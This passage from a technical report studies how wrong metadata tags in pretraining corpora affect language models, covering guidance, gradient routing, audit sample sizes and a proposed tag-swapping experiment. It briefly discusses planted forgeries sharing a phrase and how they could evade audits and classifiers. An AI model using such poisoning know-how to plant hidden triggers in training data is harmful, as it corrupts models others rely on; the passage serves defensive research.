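Guidance also helps more when the tag is rare, which is useful because small flip rates contaminate rare tags most. If the tag covered half of the corpus, guidance of the same strength would reduce misfiled ordinary text from 10% to 3.2% instead of 0.8%. Guidance also reduces the share of genuine documents that read like ordinary text, because it can't distinguish them from misfiled ones.

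### Why token-by-token guidance differs

In practice, guidance rescales the probabilities at each token, whereas the calculation above rescales them once over all possible texts. The results are the same if a single word reveals the kind of text, but not if the evidence builds up over several words.

Suppose there are only two possible opening words. One opens 80% of genuine texts and 20% of misfiled ones, the other opens the rest of each, and the second word always shows whether the text is genuine. In the first case from the table, token-by-token guidance leaves 0.5% misfiled text, while whole-text guidance leaves 0.8%. But token-by-token guidance also reduces the less typical opening from 20% of the genuine texts to about 10%, because it penalizes that opening before the second word can show that the text is genuine. Over a long text, many such adjustments could make the output exaggerate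 whatever is typical of the tag.

Fan and colleagues also caution that the guided probabilities no longer represent the model's uncertainty. They therefore couldn't use their usual benchmarks, which compare the probabilities of possible answers, and instead had GPT-4o rate generated text. They chose a guidance strength of 1.5 after trying several values. Guidance raised the rating of health texts from 8.14 to 8.70 with a medical site's address as the tag, and the rating of history texts from 5.80 to 6.73 with Britannica's address.

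Some of the improvement may come from the words in the tag. Fan and colleagues ran the same test on a model trained without tags, with "Quality Score: 5" in its prompt. Guidance raised its history rating from 5.68 to 7.04, higher than the 6.45 of the model trained with quality scores. The ratings therefore can't show how well guidance suppresses misfiled documents.

Na and colleagues tested guidance in diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. The errors still harmed guidance, whether it used a separate classifier or compared the model's own predictions with and without the label. Adding their reweighting method to guidance produced images that matched their classes better at the same overall quality. In the idealized whole-image calculation, a guidance strength of 1.5 would reduce the wrong images from 40% to about 15%, so some damage should remain.

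### Confining what the model learns

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes another approach, which keeps unwanted text in training but limits which parameters it can change. During training, gradients flow backward through the network and determine how each parameter changes. The developer multiplies them by a document-dependent mask, usually made of ones and zeros, so that a labeled document updates only a chosen region of the network. The forward computation stays the same. After training, the developer can remove the region and much of what it learned.

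In a corpus with author tags, a developer could let documents known to be AI-written update only one region of the model, while all other documents update the whole model. Removing that region after training should then make AI-style writing less likely under every tag. The developer needs enough correctly labeled AI documents to train the region, but doesn't need to know how many tags are wrong.

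Using a gradient mask to confine learning from AI-tagged documents to designated parameters can also limit the effect of some mislabeled documents. Once those parameters have learned to predict AI text, an AI document with a human tag may mostly update them too, even though no mask confines it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports this effect for an improved variant called selective gradient masking, in which unlabeled examples of the target text mainly updated the designated parameters. By contrast, a document that slips past a data filter can update the entire model.

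*Beyond Data Filtering* tested the method on a bilingual version of TinyStories, a set of simple stories, aiming to remove one of the languages, and found it robust to label noise. A second experiment, on removing knowledge of biology, compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper also cites earlier evidence that gradient routing removes knowledge better than filtering when labels contain errors. In its own tests, larger models confined the target knowledge more effectively, which suggests that protection against undiscovered examples improves as models grow.

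*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several kinds of dangerous knowledge, each in a module that the developer can switch on or off. One such model could approximate several models, each trained with a different category of data filtered out. According to the paper's Alignment Forum version, the result held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the research is preliminary and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

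Text in another language or about biology differs from ordinary text more clearly than AI prose differs from human prose. AI and human authors use the same grammar and facts, so it is uncertain how much of what makes AI writing distinctive would be learned in one region of the model. A forgery unlike the labeled AI documents would probably train the rest of the model, because the region would have learned nothing that helps predict it. Human documents with a false AI tag train only the region, so the model loses whatever it learned from them when the developer removes that region.

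### What has been tried on tagged language models

Researchers have used "unknown" tags, tag dropout and guidance on language models with metadata tags, but apparently never with a known share of wrong tags. Maini and colleagues used a rule related to the stricter one when they kept the higher of two risk scores, but they applied it to a tag for harmful text and didn't measure the rule's own effect. The evidence for robust training with a transition matrix comes from image generators and classifiers. Selective gradient masking has the most direct evidence on mislabeled text in pretraining, but those experiments removed a language or a subject and did not steer the model with a tag.

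## How can the error rate and its effect be measured?

A developer can estimate a tag's contamination share, η, by checking a random sample of the documents that carry it. Sampling works well for common errors but poorly for finding a few hundred forgeries. To measure how a model responds to wrong tags, the developer has to train several models on the same text with different shares of wrong tags.

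### How many documents to check

If a share η of the documents under a tag is mislabeled, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − η)ⁿ, or about e^(−ηn). This chance falls to 5% when ηn reaches 3. After n checks without an error, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that η is below about 3/n.

| Upper limit on η | Checks needed, if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
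| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.0025% | 120,000 |

Any errors found raise the limit. Three errors in 3,000 checks suggest that η is 0.1%, but it could be as high as 0.26%.

The last row uses the forged share from the earlier example, 250 forgeries among 10 million documents. At one minute per document, 120,000 checks would take a reviewer about a year of full-time work. An audit of 3,000 documents has a 7% chance of including a forgery, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

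Searching for something the forgeries share should take less work. Suppose a search for odd phrases that recur on unrelated sites narrows the 10 million documents to 100,000, including all 250 forgeries. A random sample of 1,200 documents from that list then has a 95% chance of including at least one forgery. The search could fail if the forger varied the wording and planted a topic rather than a phrase.

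### Sampling within each tag

In the earlier corpus of a million documents, the trusted tag was on 50,000 genuine documents and, wrongly, on 9,500 others. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole corpus would contain about 28 wrong tags, so the developer might report an error rate of 1%. But all 28 would be among the roughly 180 sampled documents with the trusted tag, where the error rate is 16%. Checking 300 documents with that tag would take a tenth of the work and find about 48 errors.

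Language labels in real data have the same problem. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers check about 100 lines per language in several web collections, including OSCAR and mC4.

| Collection | Wrong language, weighted by size | Wrong language, each language counted equally | Languages with over half their lines wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 0.5% | 6.3% | 3 of 51 |
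| mC4 | 2.3% | 16.0% | 4 of 48 |

A model trained on mC4 with language tags would learn most tags from fairly clean text and a few from text that is mostly in other languages. The equal-weight averages don't represent every language in the collections, because Kreutzer and colleagues focused on the smallest ones. A sample of 100 lines is also small, since a language whose sample contains no errors could still have an error rate of 3%.

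### How often automatic labels are wrong

Labeling tools often do much worse on web pages than on the clean text developers test them on. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers using F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses, with 100 being perfect. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on lines from the web. The two tests covered different sets of languages, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap. The best of the eight tools scored 79.3 on the web lines.

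Human reviewers make mistakes too. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found conflicting labels on 3.2% of the lines that more than one person had labeled, and more than half of these conflicts were between kinds of Arabic. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct tags, a corpus with no wrong tags will seem to have an error rate of 2%, however many documents they check.

Checking whether a person or an AI system wrote a text is harder. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They set their main detector to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These false alarms clustered on particular websites, perhaps because the detector reacted to page templates. In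 other languages, it caught only 36% of the AI texts in a benchmark.

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. If the detector flags a share f of the documents under a human-author tag, catches a share s of AI texts and wrongly flags a share a of human texts, then

η = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose η is 1%, s is 72% and a is 4.5%. The detector flags about 5.2% of the documents, and the formula recovers the correct η from the true values of s and a. But a developer who used the benchmark's false-alarm rate of 1% would estimate η at 5.9%. An error of half a percentage point in a changes the estimate to 0.3% or 1.7%, so this method can't reliably show that a tag is 99% clean. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction, yet their estimates for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9% across groups of websites, when the true share was probably close to zero.

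An estimated 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On the sites that other important sites link to most, the share was 11.6%. A developer who gave a human-author tag to every page on those sites would therefore start with an error rate η of about 12%. The tag would be much more reliable for pages collected before 2022. A second, commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 of them.

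These figures depend on whether AI-edited text counts as AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) similarly reports that the detector GPTZero's false alarm rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and accepted less confident ones.

Quality scores can't be checked against an independent right answer. Fan and colleagues' classifier was trained on another model's ratings, so comparing its scores with those ratings would show only how well it imitates that model. It is easier to check whether a date is too early, because a page dated 2015 that mentions ChatGPT must have the wrong date or have been edited later.

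### Finding errors with a classifier

A classifier can help reviewers find probable errors. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) train one to predict the recorded labels and score each example with a version that wasn't trained on it. They set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to that label across the examples that carry it. If the threshold for "AI" is 70% and the classifier gives a document tagged "human" an 80% probability of being AI-written, the document counts as a probable error. They estimate the error rates by counting such cases for every pair of labels and scaling the counts to the number of examples with each label.

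When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, this method found 86% to 88% of the errors, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images and confirmed a problem in 58%, counting images that fitted several labels. On Amazon reviews, the method tended to misjudge sarcasm.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. At the CIFAR-10 rates, a set of a thousand documents with ten mislabeled would get about nine correct flags and 100 false ones. A classifier trained on labels this clean should do better, but the raw number of flags could still greatly overstate η.

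The method also assumes that errors depend only on an example's true class. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-100, where its F1 score was 0.73 for random errors, 0.75 for class-dependent errors and 0.58 for content-dependent errors. The comparison is rough because the shares of wrong labels were 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively, and rare errors are harder to find.

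Content-dependent errors can make the estimated error rate too low. If 1,000 AI articles carry a human tag and 600 of them look human-written, the classifier may find only the other 400. The classifier can also miss forgeries that share a planted phrase, because it may learn that the phrase is a sign of human writing. With four-fold cross-validation, about 187 of 250 such forgeries remain in the training data when the classifier scores the rest.

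Reviewers can estimate the error rate without relying on the classifier's assumptions by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged documents. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 of the 100,000 documents under a tag. Reviewers check 500 of these and find 290 errors, which suggests about 2,900 errors among all the flagged documents. They also check 1,000 unflagged documents and find no errors, so the 95,000 unflagged documents probably contain fewer than 285. The contamination share is then about 3%, whatever caused the errors.

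### A controlled experiment

A developer could measure the effect of wrong tags by training models on identical text and changing only the tags. The corpus might contain a million news articles and a million forum posts, tagged "news" and "forum". To make η 10%, the developer swaps the tags of 100,000 articles with those of 100,000 posts. Each tag still covers a million documents, so only the match between tags and texts has changed.

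News and forum posts would be a better choice for the first experiment than human and AI writing, because they are easier to tell apart. Everything a language model writes is AI text, so an AI-text detector might flag its output under either tag.

The main runs would use contamination shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, with three ways of choosing the misfiled posts:

- at random
- by content, taking the posts that look most like news
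- by subject, taking only posts about gardening, for example

With two model sizes and three repeats of each setting, the experiment requires 96 runs. That is realistic for small models, since Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models for their main experiment.

Exchanging tags also removes correct ones. At η = 30%, 300,000 news articles lose their "news" tag. A control run that removes the tags from the same documents instead of exchanging them would show how much of the damage comes from losing correct tags. Peng and Jin avoided this kind of loss by training longer on noisier data, but when half of GPT-2's target tokens were random, training failed until they made the batches twelve times as large. Batch size should stay the same in every run here, because it affected how much models relied on tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

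Further runs would test whether the share or the number of misfiled documents matters. In a corpus ten times as large, the developer could keep the share at 0.1%, which raises the number under each tag from 1,000 to 10,000, or keep the number at 1,000, which lowers the share to 0.01%. The mixture law predicts no change in forum-style output in the first case and a tenfold drop in the second. If the number matters instead, the output should change little in the second case. A planted phrase that appears only in the misfiled posts is an exception, because the law predicts that it will bring out forum text equally often in both corpora.

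### What the mixture law predicts

The table gives the predictions for "news" when the errors are random. The third column is for a prompt that is 100 times as likely to open a forum post as a news article. The fourth column gives the tag's authority.

| Contamination share (η) | Forum-style texts, no prompt | Forum-style texts, forum-like prompt | Evidence that cancels the tag | Largest rise in loss per news article |
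|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | no limit | none |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 6.9 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 4.6 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 3% | 3% | 76% | 3.5 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 2.2 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 30% | 30% | 98% | 0.8 nats | 0.36 nats |

For the second column, the developer prompts the model with only the tag and samples texts without adjusting the model's probabilities. The 4,096 samples that Gao and colleagues used to measure toxicity would be too few at η = 0.1%, because only about four of them should be forum texts. A classifier can sort the samples, but it will make some mistakes, so the developer should also run it on the training documents tagged "news" and compare the results. Under the mixture law, the classifier should find the same share of forum texts in both sets. This also works for content-dependent errors, even though the classifier will overlook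 many of the misfiled posts.

If forum-style output stays near zero at 1% and 3% and then jumps at 10%, real models have a threshold that the law does not predict. If forum-style output is well above η, the model has generalized beyond the misfiled posts or has not learned the tags properly. If the larger model comes closer to the prediction than the smaller one, the smaller one probably lacked capacity or training.

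For the third column, the developer can use the model trained without errors to estimate how much more likely each prompt is under "forum" than under "news". The amount of forum-like text the other models produce should then follow the prompt-weight formula. If forum-like prompts lead to no more forum-like text than neutral ones, the formula is wrong for these models.

A developer can measure the effect of conflicts between tag and text without sampling, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to new forum posts under the two tags. At η = 1%, each post's log-probability should be about 4.6 nats lower under "news", and most of the difference should arise in the first few sentences. After that, the tag should hardly matter because the earlier text is enough to identify the document as a forum post. If the difference keeps growing to the end of the post, the model is relying on the tag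 long after an ideal model would have discounted it.

Errors clustered in one subject provide another test. Suppose η is 1%, all the misfiled posts are about gardening, and 2% of the genuine news articles are too. The tag then covers 10,000 misfiled posts and 19,800 genuine articles on gardening, so 34% of the texts the model writes about gardening under that tag should be in forum style. On other subjects, the figure should be zero. Forum style in articles about taxes would refute the law's prediction and show that the effect of wrong tags spreads between subjects.

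The law doesn't predict benchmark scores, so the experiment also needs a model of each size trained without tags. If a model trained with wrong tags scores clearly below the untagged model of the same size, the tags lower performance in a way the law doesn't account for.

### Why loss and benchmarks can miss the damage

The last column of the table shows that contamination would barely change the loss. Gao and colleagues report perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token, and their untagged model had a perplexity of 13.2. For articles of a thousand tokens, perplexity would rise by at most 0.005 even if 30% of the model's news articles were forum posts.

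Perplexity also predicted benchmark performance poorly in these experiments. The tagged model scored higher on the benchmarks than the untagged one, although its perplexity was slightly worse, at 13.3. A second untagged model, trained on 50% more text, had a better perplexity of 12.9 but only matched the tagged model's average score.

A tag can fail without affecting benchmark scores because the prompts usually don't include tags. Adding tags to the questions may not help much. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of two web addresses, a 10% contamination share would narrow the largest gap by only about 1.5 points if accuracy followed the mixture law. With their 1,000 questions per benchmark, chance alone could change the gap by more than a point. In text the model writes freely, the same contamination should raise the share of wrong-type outputs from zero to 10%, which a few hundred samples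 would show.
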